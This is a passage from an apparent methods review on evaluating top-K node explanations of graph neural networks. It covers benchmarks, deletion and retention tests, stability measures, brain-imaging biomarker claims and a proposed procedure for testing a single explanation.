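Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did best overall, and the benchmark paper recommends Input×Gradient because it is about 100 times faster. GNNExplainer ranked features well in node classification (0.90) but was close to random on edges. A likely reason is that its mask values tend towards 0 or 1, which leaves many edges nearly tied. *Measuring What Matters* instead attributes the weakness of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to a lack of access to the model's internals. That can't be right for GNNExplainer, which uses the model's gradients to adjust its mask.

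Even with a good ranking, it could take many deletions to change a prediction. In node classification, when edges were deleted in the order given by Integrated Gradients, the prediction changed after 37 deletions on average, so deleting only the top 10 edges could easily leave it unchanged.

A comparison with random deletions has an advantage over plain Fid+. Random deletions produce unfamiliar graphs too, so a ranking gets less credit for damage that any deletion would do. But the size of a pertinence score is hard to interpret, because ties count as failures. In the five-atom molecule, the nitro group is worth 6 points, the two chlorines are worth 2.5 each, and the threshold is 5.5. The leave-one-out ranking of its atoms starts with an atom of the nitro group. Deleting it lowers the score from 11 to 5 and changes the label at once, so no other first deletion could do better. Yet a random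 order also starts with a nitro atom 60% of the time, which gives a tie, so the ranking has a pertinence of only 0.4. Adding 18 irrelevant atoms to the molecule raises the pertinence to 0.87, because a random order then rarely starts with a nitro atom.

None of the benchmark's ten tasks is graph classification, and the explainers it tests rank edges and features, not nodes. Its selection rules also excluded SubgraphX and PGExplainer. So the good results for gradient methods may not carry over to top-K nodes in a graph classifier. In *GInX-Eval*, which used graph classifiers but retrained them, random deletion removed more informative edges than Integrated Gradients did.

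*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes five safety tests of methods for learning from graphs. One checks whether the highlighted parts of a graph support the prediction better than random parts do.

### Known answers

Other benchmarks use graphs for which the right explanation is supposedly known. *GraphXAI*, a 2023 library from Agarwal and colleagues, includes a generator called ShapeGGen that plants a pattern in artificial graphs, and this pattern is the expected explanation. For real molecules, the expected explanation comes from chemistry. It is the benzene ring in the Benzene dataset, and a fluorine atom together with a carbonyl group in Fluoride-Carbonyl.

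The chemical patterns used as keys don't always match the labels. Before using Fluoride-Carbonyl, Zhang and colleagues removed positive molecules that lacked the pattern and negative ones that contained it. A classifier that labels one of these molecules correctly must be using something other than the key.

Two benchmarks from 2025 avoid this mismatch by construction. *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) extracts keys from existing datasets with the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure. The procedure gives every node a colour, which at first is its atom type. In each round, a node gets a new colour that encodes the colours of its neighbours. After one round, the colour of the nitrogen in nitrobenzene stands for "one carbon and two oxygens".

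The method finds a colour that is much more common in one class than in the other. It then discards the exceptions, so the colour occurs in every remaining molecule of one class and in none of the other. If the colour took two rounds to compute, the key is every node with that colour plus all nodes within two edges of it. For nitrobenzene, the one-round colour of the nitrogen would give a key containing the nitrogen, both oxygens and the neighbouring carbon.

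The result is *OpenGraphXAI*, a set of 15 datasets of 901 to 5,872 molecules each. Five have a key for both classes, and the other ten have a key for only one. Fontanesi and colleagues stress that the patterns need not be meaningful to a chemist.

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) labels molecules by patterns chosen in advance. It uses 50,000 real molecules from a public database for seven tasks. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and any halogen, respectively. Two are to detect larger structures, namely indole (a pair of fused rings) and any of a list of fragments known to cause false positives in drug screening (PAINS). The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

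*B-XAIC* also tests explanations for molecules in which the pattern is absent. If a molecule is negative because it has no boron, no atom in it should stand out. An explanation passes if none of its scores is an outlier, meaning far outside the range of the middle half of the scores. A top-K list can't show that no atom stands out, because it always contains K atoms.

When the pattern is present, both benchmarks grade explanations by AUC, the chance that an atom in the answer key gets a higher score than an atom outside it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. The table shows results for graph isomorphism networks, averaged over the 20 answer keys in *OpenGraphXAI* and over the tasks in *B-XAIC*.

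| Explainer | *OpenGraphXAI*, AUC | *B-XAIC*, AUC when present | *B-XAIC*, passes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.85 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Saliency | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Guided Backpropagation | – | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Input×Gradient | – | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Shapley (sampled) | – | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Deconvolution | – | 0.54 | 0.74 |
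| GraphMask | – | 0.50 | 0.66 |

CAM came first on 13 of the 15 *OpenGraphXAI* datasets. In a statistical test of the rankings, it was significantly better than the other explainers, none of which differed significantly from random scores. But all the models had a sum readout and a linear output layer, which let CAM divide the output exactly among the final node states, so its lead may shrink with other readouts.

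Saliency has the most puzzling results. Its AUC on one *OpenGraphXAI* dataset was 0.02, so reversing its ranking would have given a nearly perfect explanation. One possible reason is that gradients give higher scores to well-connected nodes, as they did to the middle node of the chain A–B–C. A pattern at the end of a molecule, such as the short carbon chain that Fontanesi and colleagues use as an example, would then rank low. In *B-XAIC*, by contrast, three of the seven keys consist of single unusual atoms, and every method scored highest on these.

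The *B-XAIC* results also show a trade-off. Guided Backpropagation and saliency were best at finding patterns but often highlighted parts of molecules that contained no pattern. Deconvolution and GNNExplainer did better on molecules without the pattern, but their AUC of 0.54 on molecules with it suggests that their explanations were often uninformative for both kinds.

### When the model has learned something else

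A low score against a known answer can be the model's fault. The key describes how the dataset's labels came about, and a classifier can get those labels right in another way. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this objection in 2021, in a paper called *When comparing to ground truth is wrong*. The problem can arise in several ways, even with a perfectly accurate model:

- **One label is the default.** Suppose graphs with a house pattern have label 1 and graphs with a grid have label 0. A model can look only for houses and answer 0 when it finds none. The key for label 0 is the grid, which this model ignores, so an explainer that correctly gives the grid no special importance gets a poor score.
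- **Part of the pattern is enough.** A house is a square with a triangle on top. If the graphs contain no other triangles, the model needs to find only the triangle. A correct explanation then has three of the house's five nodes.
- **The pattern occurs twice.** If a molecule has two nitro groups, the key contains both, but a model that checks only whether there is at least one doesn't need the second.

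Fontanesi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on artificial graphs in which different types of graph network reached perfect accuracy while relying on equally valid patterns that differed from the planted ones.

*OpenGraphXAI* answers part of the objection. Its keys come from the same colouring procedure that sets the limit on what message-passing networks can distinguish, so the model can always learn the pattern, but it may not do so. The two classes in each dataset come from different classes of the original data and may differ in other ways that the model can use. The model may also need only part of the neighbourhood that the key covers.

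*B-XAIC* handles the problem of a default label by treating an explanation with no highlights as correct when the pattern is absent. This still makes an assumption about the model. If a classifier has learned to treat a particular fragment as evidence against boron, an unusual score for that fragment would be justified.

Proszewska and colleagues also argue from their best model's accuracy that it probably uses the right chemistry. It had an F1 score of at least 98% on five of the seven tasks and about 93% on PAINS and large rings. High accuracy is weak evidence of this, since the network that McCloskey and colleagues tested was almost perfect on held-out molecules and still hadn't learned the rule. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee what their models rely on, and that either the model or the explainer could be responsible for a poor result.

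Results on PAINS suggest that the model affects how well explainers score. The models' F1 scores ranged from 54% to 93%, and the more accurate models tended to get explanations closer to the ground truth. The less accurate ones had probably not learned all the fragments, so no faithful explainer could have found the ones they missed.

*Measuring What Matters* avoids the objection altogether by not using an answer key. The price is that all its evidence comes from altered graphs.

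### Repeated runs

An explanation that changes with every run of the explainer is hard to trust. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) checked whether GNNExplainer's explanations change between runs. They trained three types of graph neural network to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs from Barabási–Albert graphs. Links in an Erdős–Rényi graph are placed at random, so most nodes have a similar number of them. A Barabási–Albert graph has a few hubs with far more links than the other nodes.

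Each node had four features: its degree (number of links), the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number, which is high for nodes in densely connected parts of the graph. All the models reached 100% accuracy. GNNExplainer then gave each feature an importance score, averaged over the nodes of each graph.

The scores changed with the type of network, the number of layers, the size of the node states and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient had a consistently low score. The scores were also unstable when the models had to distinguish randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and US air routes.

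Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also consider it a failure that degree was rarely the most important feature, since in theory the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions. This criticism is less convincing, because a model can use any consequence of that difference. Both kinds of graph had the same average degree by design, and the models averaged over nodes before predicting, so the average degree of neighbours, which hubs push up, may well have been an easier signal to use.

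The effect of the random seed is better evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show whether the model or the explainer is responsible, because changing the seed produced a new model as well as a new explanation. As the paper recognises, two equally accurate models may rely on different features, in which case different explanations would be correct. But GNNExplainer's edge rankings also varied when Di Mauro and colleagues kept the model fixed, so at least some of the instability comes from the explainer.

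This seems to contradict the stability of 0.96 to 0.99 that *Measuring What Matters* reports for GNNExplainer's edge scores, also on fixed models. But its measure compares the scores themselves, not their order:

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2\|$$

Here $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$ are the scores from two runs, scaled to length 1. Suppose one run gives four edges the scores 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.49, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.50. The order is reversed and the top-2 sets have no edge in common, yet the stability is 0.98. Even two long lists of random scores between 0 and 1 would have a stability of about 0.65. Similar scores don't guarantee similar top-K sets, so someone who plans to show a top-K set should compare the sets from repeated runs.

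A stable ranking can also be unfaithful. Saliency gives identical results every time, but its pertinence on edges was only 0.57 to 0.68. An explainer that listed atoms alphabetically would also be perfectly stable, without using the model at all. Conversely, some instability is harmless. For the brain scan with 60 equally overactive regions, an explainer that returns a different top-10 list each time reveals the tie that a fixed list would hide.

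### Performance on unfamiliar data

Zhang and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help train a better model. They reason that the true causes of a label stay the same when other properties of the data change. If an explainer has found those causes, a new model that relies mainly on them should perform better on unfamiliar graphs.

The procedure has several steps. The explainer scores the nodes of each graph, and the top 30% are kept. From these sets, the method extracts the most common connected pattern and marks every occurrence of it in the data. It then trains a new model with an extra penalty on the gradients of unmarked nodes, which discourages the model from using them. Finally, it tests this model on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The explanation-generalisation score (EGS) is the percentage improvement over a model trained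 without the penalty:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets. Guidance with the correct patterns improved graph attention networks by 0.01% to 10.58% in the main comparisons, but graph isomorphism networks sometimes got worse on Fluoride-Carbonyl. Each reported figure is the highest of several EGS values from different test sets, which biases it upward. Even if guidance had no real effect, chance variation would make the highest value positive more often than not.

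On mutagenicity, most of the eight explainers improved performance, but by less than the correct patterns did. Input×Gradient, which *Measuring What Matters* recommends, lowered performance in two of the four settings.

On artificial graphs where the correct pattern was a triangle, many explainers had an EGS of exactly zero. We can learn little about the explanations from these scores, because the most common pattern in the explainers' top nodes was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in such graphs. The method therefore marked every node, and the penalty had no effect on training.

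Zhang and colleagues designed EGS to test whether an explanation identifies the causes of the label, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. They point out that a high fidelity score can't establish this. The earlier classifier, for example, relies on chlorines as a shortcut. Suppose that chlorine doesn't predict mutagenicity in the test data. A faithful explainer highlights the chlorines, and a new model that concentrates on them will do badly on the test data, so the explanation gets a low EGS. An explainer that ignored the classifier and highlighted a real cause would get a higher score.

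EGS is a less direct test of any one top-K set because it replaces the explanations of individual graphs with a common pattern. That may be useful to a chemist looking for mechanisms that hold across many compounds. It is less useful to someone who needs to know why a model rejected one compound, because it scores the common pattern in a different model.

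## What do top-K brain regions show?

Brain-imaging researchers also look for patterns that hold across many cases. They train a classifier to tell patients from healthy people, rank the brain regions by importance, and often present the top regions as biomarkers, or measurable signs of the disorder. In doing so, they claim both that the classifier relies on these regions and that the disorder affects them.

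### From a scan to a graph

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with the activity of nerve cells. Researchers divide the brain into regions with a standard atlas and average the signal within each region. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *GAT-LI*, a study of autism, describe the usual next steps. They calculate the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the signals of every pair of regions, which gives a 110 × 110 matrix for their 110 regions. Each region becomes a node, the correlations determine the edges, and the features of region $i$ are its row of the matrix:

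$$h_i = (\rho_{i1}, \rho_{i2}, \dots, \rho_{iN})$$

This row is the region's connectivity profile. It describes how closely the region's activity follows that of every other region.

Studies differ in which pairs of brain regions they connect with an edge. Hu, Cao and colleagues connect every pair, because dropping weak edges lowered their model's accuracy. BrainIB++, a schizophrenia classifier from a different group (Hu and colleagues), connects only pairs whose correlation exceeds 0.4, which leaves about 477 of 5,460 possible edges. *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder* (Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues, 2023) keeps the strongest half. Its node features come from the correlation matrix before this step, so they include correlations too weak to become edges.

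### Deleting a region leaves its correlations behind

Suppose a scan has only three regions, A, B and C, with these correlations:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.48 \\ 0.6 & 0.48 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we delete node A and its row, B still has the features (0.8, 1, 0.48) and C still has (0.6, 0.48, 1). The first number in each is that region's correlation with A. Because the matrix is symmetric, every correlation in A's row also appears in another region's row, so deleting the row removes no information. To remove A's correlations, we also have to set its column to zero, which leaves (0, 1, 0.48) for B and (0, 0.48, 1) for C.

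Deleting only a region's row, and not its column, can reverse the result of a deletion test. Suppose a classifier predicts "patient" whenever any two regions have a correlation above 0.7. If we delete only A's row, its 0.8 correlation with B remains in B's row, so the prediction stays the same and A looks unnecessary. If we also clear A's column, the prediction changes.

The effect grows with the number of regions. Deleting the rows of K regions out of N removes only the correlations among those K regions, while clearing their columns too removes every correlation that involves them:

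$$\text{rows only: } \frac{K(K-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{rows and columns: } \frac{K(K-1)}{2} + K(N-K)$$

In a brain graph with 105 regions, removing the top 20 can delete only the 190 correlations between them or all 1,890 that involve at least one of them, which is 3% or 35% of the 5,460 correlations. A retention test can keep more than intended. If the 20 regions keep their full rows, the classifier still receives 1,890 correlations, although only 190 are between the selected regions. The same 20 regions can look unnecessary in the removal test and sufficient in the retention test, largely because each correlation appears in the rows of both regions it connects.

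Even clearing the column leaves some information about A in the matrix. The correlation between B and C remains, and its value of 0.48 is what we would expect if B and C were related only through A (0.8 × 0.6).

Each correlation also belongs to two regions. A model that relies on the correlation between regions A and B can get it from either region's row, so two equally accurate models could rank different regions first, and both rankings could be faithful. The ten connections that Hu, Cao and colleagues found most important for autism involve 12 regions, and the left frontal pole is part of five of them. It would probably rank near the top of a list of regions, but the list wouldn't show which of its connections mattered.

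### Agreement with earlier studies

The most common support for a list of regions is that earlier studies found the same ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Information bottleneck-guided heterogeneous graph Learning for interpretable neurodevelopmental Disorder diagnosis*, put a number on this agreement. They trained a model to recognise autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from graphs with 116 regions. An information bottleneck is a training principle that compresses the input while keeping what helps to predict the label. They took the 30 regions with the highest information scores and compared them with regions from large imaging studies, 45 for autism and 42 for ADHD, using the Jaccard overlap:

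$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap was 0.484 for autism and 0.424 for ADHD. With lists of these sizes, that corresponds to about 24 and 21 of the 30 regions. Random lists would share about 12 and 11 with the literature, so the agreement is well above chance. (Li and colleagues also describe the autism overlap as approximately 70% of the regions, which would be 21 of 30 and a Jaccard overlap of only 0.39.)

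But the reference lists may not be independent of the model. The autism list begins with the eight regions that Li and colleagues name as the model's highest-scoring, in the same order, and the ADHD list begins with the model's top seven. Someone may have sorted the lists afterwards, which would not affect the overlap, but the order is a reason to ask how Li and colleagues chose the reference regions. They also recommend checking that the biomarkers match established knowledge when choosing the model's settings. If the settings are chosen this way, the match is no longer independent evidence.

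The top 30 regions are also only part of the classifier's input. Li and colleagues' pooling step averages over all 116 regions, and their classifier also uses each person's age, sex, handedness and scanning site.

Experts have a firmer basis for naming the right regions when the label is a task the person performs in the scanner. In *BrainMAP*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise which of seven tasks a person was performing, using graphs with 360 regions. For the movement task, they compared the models' top regions with a list from experts. Hit@10 is usually defined as the percentage of the expert regions that appear in the top ten, and Hit@30 as the percentage that appear in the top 30. A random ranking would score about 3 on Hit@10 and about 8 on Hit@30.

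| Model | Task accuracy (%) | Hit@10 | Hit@30 | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResGCN | 93.8 | 6.3 | 21.9 | GNNExplainer |
| GraphGPS | 92.1 | 8.8 | 24.4 | GNNExplainer |
| Graph-Mamba | 94.2 | 15.0 | 31.3 | method for Mamba models |
| BrainMAP | 94.7 | 19.4 | 33.8 | method for Mamba models |

Wang and colleagues conclude that BrainMAP locates the active regions most precisely. However, the two highest-scoring models share one explainer and the two lowest-scoring models share another, so the explainers could account for much of the difference. The comparison between BrainMAP and Graph-Mamba is fairer, and the gap between those two models is small.

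About two-thirds of the expert regions are missing even from BrainMAP's top 30. That doesn't prove the explanation wrong, because the model has to distinguish movement from six other tasks. A region that is active in all seven doesn't help it do that, even if the region is important for movement.

### Effect on the classifier

Two studies also tested how changing the input affected the model. Hu, Cao and colleagues used scans of 505 people with autism and 530 without, and their model was right 68% of the time. They scored all 12,100 entries of the feature matrix with GNNExplainer. Setting the 605 highest-scoring entries to zero lowered accuracy to 64.7%, and setting the top 2,115 to zero lowered it to 56.0%, not far above the 51% a model would get by always answering "no autism".

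Removing GNNExplainer's top entries also changed the predictions more than removing the same number chosen by a gradient method, which is some evidence that its ranking is better. But Hu, Cao and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove random entries, so we can't tell how much of the effect any large deletion would have caused. A correlation of zero also means that two regions are unrelated, so zeroing an entry gives the model different information rather than simply removing it. And each correlation appears twice in the matrix, so zeroing one entry may leave its copy in place.

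The test also provides little evidence about the connections the paper discusses, because it removed 605 entries to lower performance by about three percentage points, while the paper interprets just ten connections. Only three of the ten differed between people with and without autism at the usual 5% level, and none would pass a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The model could still use them by combining connections that differ little on their own, but neither the deletions nor the group comparison shows that these ten matter much.

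Gallo and colleagues trained models to recognise depression in two large collections of brain scans, one with 2,338 people and the other with 1,039, then masked each of the 112 regions in the test data, one at a time. Only the thalamus and Heschl's gyrus had large effects in both collections. Masking the thalamus lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in the larger collection and 6.3 in the smaller one, and masking Heschl's gyrus lowered it by 4.1 and 6.0. Average accuracy was only about 61%, and guessing would give 50%, so each of these regions accounts for a sizeable part of the models' advantage over guessing.

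This is the most direct evidence of reliance among these studies, but the size of the drops is hard to interpret. Gallo and colleagues describe deleting the region's row in their methods, but in their discussion they describe removing its connections with the rest of the brain, which would include the column. If they deleted only the row, other regions' features still contained the missing correlations, and a region with a small drop could be more important than it looks. A blank row may also be unlike anything in the training data, which could make some drops too large. Masking one region at a time can also miss regions that carry the same information.

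The drops are also averages over many people and ten repetitions of training and testing, so they don't explain why one model labelled a particular person as depressed.

### Repeated results

Researchers also check whether the same regions reappear when a model is retrained. Li and colleagues compared the top-30 lists from ten training runs, each with a different part of the data held out. The average Dice overlap, which for lists of equal length is the share of regions in common, was 0.73 for autism and 0.71 for ADHD, or 21 to 22 of the 30 regions. Random lists would share about eight. The comparison between runs is a mild test of stability because any two runs shared at least three-quarters of their training data and every run used the same random seed.

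Gallo and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect because they trained separate models on separate groups of people, mostly from different countries. GNNExplainer also ranked the connection between the left and right thalamus among the ten most influential in both collections. The thalamus was the only region that both methods picked out in both collections.

Still, a model can repeatedly rely on the wrong thing. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-REFINE*, warn that a stable explanation may describe a stable shortcut. Their method deals with explanations of models that estimate a person's age from brain connectivity, and it keeps three questions apart. It first asks whether a finding recurs when the model is retrained from different random starts, and gives it the score

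$$\rho = \min\{\rho^{\text{sup}}, \rho^{\text{cov}}, \rho^{\text{stab}}\}$$

A finding's score is the lowest of three measures, which are how many runs reproduce it, how widely it can be assessed, and how closely the runs agree. A finding that gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on these measures therefore scores 0.4. The finding also needs a separate faithfulness score above a threshold, for instance from a test that perturbs the input and measures the model's response. Only findings that pass both checks are then compared with the literature.

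The literature search for that comparison leaves out the direction of the effect the model found. For example, if the model links stronger connectivity of the hippocampus to greater age, the method searches only for how this connectivity changes with age. This makes the search less likely to favor studies that agree with the model. However, where the model's explanation conflicts with the literature, the method retrains the model to make the two agree. Later agreement on that point is a result of the training, so it no longer counts as evidence.

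### Does BrainIB++ do better than a ranking?

Hu and colleagues developed BrainIB++ as an alternative to the popular top-K ranking. It selects its explanation during training. An earlier model, BrainIB, selected connections, but BrainIB++ selects regions. A selector gives each region a probability of belonging to the subgraph, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, I(Z, Z_{\text{sub}})$$

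The first term is small when the model predicts the diagnosis well from the subgraph. The second penalises information shared between the subgraph's representation, $Z_{\text{sub}}$, and the whole graph's, $Z$. Hu and colleagues argue that the regions kept after this compression contain the information most relevant to schizophrenia, and that the explanation is therefore built into the model. However, they report their findings by averaging each region's selection probability over all participants and listing the 20 regions with the highest averages, which is again a top-K ranking.

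Part of their evidence is accuracy on three collections of scans, BSNIP, UCLA and COBRE. The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common label in the test data.

| Training → test data | BrainIB++ | Best graph network without selection | Always the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSNIP | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.56 |
| UCLA | 0.783 | 0.771 | 0.69 |
| COBRE | 0.847 | 0.823 | 0.58 |
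| BSNIP → UCLA | 0.709 | 0.594 | 0.69 |
| BSNIP → COBRE | 0.681 | 0.646 | 0.58 |

BrainIB++ ranked first in every comparison, but within a single collection its lead was smaller than the variation between test splits. Its lead was largest when it was trained on BSNIP and tested on UCLA, but even there it did only slightly better than a model that classifies everyone as healthy. Accuracy also doesn't establish faithfulness, as the model with the green and violet nodes showed.

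Hu and colleagues also point to consistency between collections. BrainIB++'s top-20 lists for BSNIP and UCLA shared eight regions (40%), compared with six and seven (30% and 35%) for a support vector machine (SVM), a standard non-graph classifier. Chance would give about four. The comparison also favours BrainIB++, because they trained a separate SVM on each collection but ran one trained selector on both, and 12 of its 20 regions still changed.

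The remaining support comes from neuroscience. Earlier studies link several of the selected regions to schizophrenia. Hu and colleagues also examined eight regions in BSNIP, and four differed between patients and controls on at least one of three connectivity measures. They single out the right calcarine cortex and the left supplementary motor area because both appeared more than once among the shared regions, but neither differed significantly on any of the three measures.

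None of this tests whether the classifier relies on the selected regions. The main paper contains no deletion or retention test, and its comparison with GNNExplainer is in the supplement. The design also gives some reason for doubt, because each selected region keeps its full connectivity profile, including its correlations with regions outside the subgraph. The loss has no term that pushes selection probabilities to exactly 0 or 1, so discarded regions may still contribute a little. In principle, the choice of regions could also encode the diagnosis, with one set selected for patients and another for controls, and averaging over all participants would hide this. BrainIB++ may be more faithful than an ordinary ranking, but the main paper doesn't establish this.

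BSNIP also offers an obvious shortcut, sex, of the kind Qiao and colleagues warn about. Men make up 64% of its patients but only 41% of its controls, so guessing the diagnosis from sex alone would be right 61% of the time, as often as the SVM was. Gallo and colleagues' models predicted sex from brain connectivity with about 68% accuracy, better than they predicted depression. A schizophrenia classifier could therefore rely partly on regions that differ between men and women. Those regions would explain the model faithfully but be misleading about the disorder. There is no evidence that BrainIB++ does this, and its 75% accuracy shows that it uses more than sex. However, neither consistency nor a plausible list of regions would rule out that it relies partly on sex.

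### Rankings as hypotheses

A list of regions can be useful even if nobody has shown that it is faithful. A brain graph has thousands of correlations, and researchers can't follow up all of them. They can use a ranking to choose which regions to study first, and the next study can test those regions without using the classifier.

For example, after their models singled out the thalamus, Gallo and colleagues compared its connections directly in patients and controls. In the larger collection, the thalamus had stronger connections with many other regions in people with depression, while most other connections were weaker. The smaller collection showed a similar pattern, though it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The differences were small, and Gallo and colleagues say the connections can't serve as a diagnostic test. But they propose that overactive links between the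 thalamus and the cortex disrupt communication elsewhere in the brain. If a study of new patients confirmed this hypothesis, it would hold even if the original ranking was unfaithful.

This defence works only if the test uses new data. Hu and colleagues trained BrainIB++ on BSNIP, used it to choose regions, and then compared patients and controls on those regions in BSNIP again. A classifier tends to pick out regions that happen to differ in its training data, so some differences will appear even if they are due to chance. (Nishino and colleagues designed their significance test for brain recordings to correct for this kind of selection.)

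A ranking should also lead to better hypotheses than simpler methods do. Gallo and colleagues found that graph networks were not clearly more accurate than SVMs. In BSNIP, the SVM also identified the postcentral gyrus on both sides, where Hu and colleagues found some of their clearest group differences. If an ordinary comparison of patients and controls suggests the same regions, the graph classifier adds little.

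The defence doesn't extend to individual diagnoses. A doctor who tells a patient that the model based its answer on the fusiform gyrus is making a claim about the model, which later studies of schizophrenia can't confirm.

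## How should one test a particular top-K explanation?

When a doctor says that a model based its diagnosis on the fusiform gyrus, we can test the claim on the model. The procedure has six steps: write down the claim, fix the choices that could affect the result, delete the top K nodes and separately retain only those nodes over a range of K, compare the top-K set with other sets, repeat the test on retrained models, and check that the test works.

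### Write down the claim

The claim "these ten regions matter" can't be tested because it doesn't specify what the classifier would predict if regions were removed. "If we keep only these ten regions of this scan, this classifier still predicts 'patient'" is a testable claim of sufficiency, and it needs a retention test. "Without these regions, the classifier would no longer predict 'patient'" is a claim of necessity and needs a deletion test.

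The steps below don't apply to lists used only as hypotheses for new studies, a use that *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) considers among the most promising in science. A list of nodes can't be tested if nobody can turn it into a specific claim of either kind.

### Fix the choices before looking

Before seeing any results, the tester should choose K, the unit to remove (nodes, edges or single features), the kind of removal and the output to measure. In the five-atom molecule, either ranking could score better, depending on the test and on K. A result that holds only under a choice made afterwards is tentative and should be checked on new graphs.

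Di Mauro and colleagues also fix the target label as the one the model gives the intact graph. If they updated it after a deletion changed the prediction, they would be measuring support for a different label.

Besides the raw score and the probability, they measure the margin, which compares the target's raw score with those of the other labels. Suppose there are two labels, the target with a raw score of 3 and the other with 1, and a deletion lowers these scores to 2 and −1. The target's score falls by 1, but its margin grows from 2 to 3, so its probability rises.

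The test also needs a rule for ordering nodes with tied scores. Di Mauro and colleagues broke ties by position in the edge list, then tried 20 random orders, which changed none of their conclusions. If the order of tied nodes changes the result, the scores alone don't determine the top-K set.

### Delete and retain over a range of K

A top-K explanation should be judged at the K that readers see, but results for other values help to explain a failure. If the top 5 atoms don't preserve the label but the top 8 do, the list is too short. If deleting the top 10 regions doesn't change the label but deleting the top 15 does, as in the scan with 60 overactive regions, the model may use all 10 and still be able to predict the same label from the others.

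Repeating the test with a second method of removing nodes shows whether the result depends on the method. To support a claim of sufficiency, one should also run the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), because an explanation that merely encodes the label can pass a retention test.

### Compare the set with other sets

A drop in the output means little until we compare it with the effects of other deletions. *Measuring What Matters* makes this comparison for whole rankings, but we can also make it for a single set. The five-atom molecule has only ten sets of three atoms, so we can list them all. Its complete nitro group (a, b and c) adds 6 points to the output, and each chlorine (d and e) adds 2.5.

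| Set of three atoms | Number of sets | Drop when deleted | Score when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Two nitro atoms and one chlorine | 6 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| One nitro atom and both chlorines | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Average | 10 | 9.0 | 3.6 |

The nitro group is the only set of three atoms that stays above the 5.5-point threshold for "mutagenic" when kept, so it is sufficient for the label and no other three atoms are. However, deleting it does less damage than deleting any other set.

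The nitro group is still necessary despite that low rank, since deleting it changes the label. Deleting any of the other nine sets does more damage because it breaks the group and also removes at least one chlorine.

Reference sets that overlap with the explanation cause the same problem in larger graphs. With 18 irrelevant atoms added, the molecule has 1,771 sets of three. None of the others keeps as many points as the nitro group, but deleting any of 630 others lowers the score at least as much, and all 630 contain part of the nitro group. None of the 1,140 sets drawn only from the other 20 atoms lowers the score by more than 5 points. Drawing reference sets from the whole graph tests whether the explanation is the most damaging set, while drawing them only from the nodes outside it tests whether its nodes matter more than the rest.

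A set claimed to be sufficient must meet the standard in that claim as well as do better than random sets. In the larger molecule, {d, e, a} keeps 5 points, and only 21 of the other 1,770 sets keep at least as many. This puts it in the top 2%, but the label still changes.

Most graphs have too many sets to list, so the tester draws a random sample. If $r$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the explanation, the p-value is

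$$p = \frac{1 + r}{1 + B}$$

For example, if 4 of 999 random sets do as well, the p-value is 0.005.

### Which comparisons are fair

At a minimum, reference sets should be the same size as the explanation. In the test used by *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), removing the explanation should reduce accuracy significantly more than removing the same number of random nodes.

It also helps to compare the top-K nodes with random sets of K nodes that have the same number of edges per node. Deleting a hub removes many edges, so a list of hubs can beat random nodes just by damaging more of the graph. If an explanation beats random sets of the same size but not these matched sets, its result may be due to the extra edges.

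Connectedness matters most for retention. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) warns that a model trained on connected graphs may do badly on fragments. Only 11 of nitrobenzene's 84 three-atom sets are connected, so a nitro group might beat most random sets simply because it is connected. For the same reason, *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* cautions against treating its comparison of top-scoring edges with connected subgraphs as a general ranking of explainers.

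Strict matching leaves fewer sets to compare. With 11 connected sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a single small molecule can't provide strong statistical evidence. The tester would have to combine results from many molecules.

It also helps to compare an explanation with simple orderings that ignore the model. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a weather-forecasting graph network by removing inputs in the order given by Integrated Gradients, in random order, and in order of feature magnitude. Ordering by magnitude is a useful check because Integrated Gradients can rank large inputs highly even if the model makes little use of them. In the chain A–B–C, Integrated Gradients ranks the nodes in the same order as their features.

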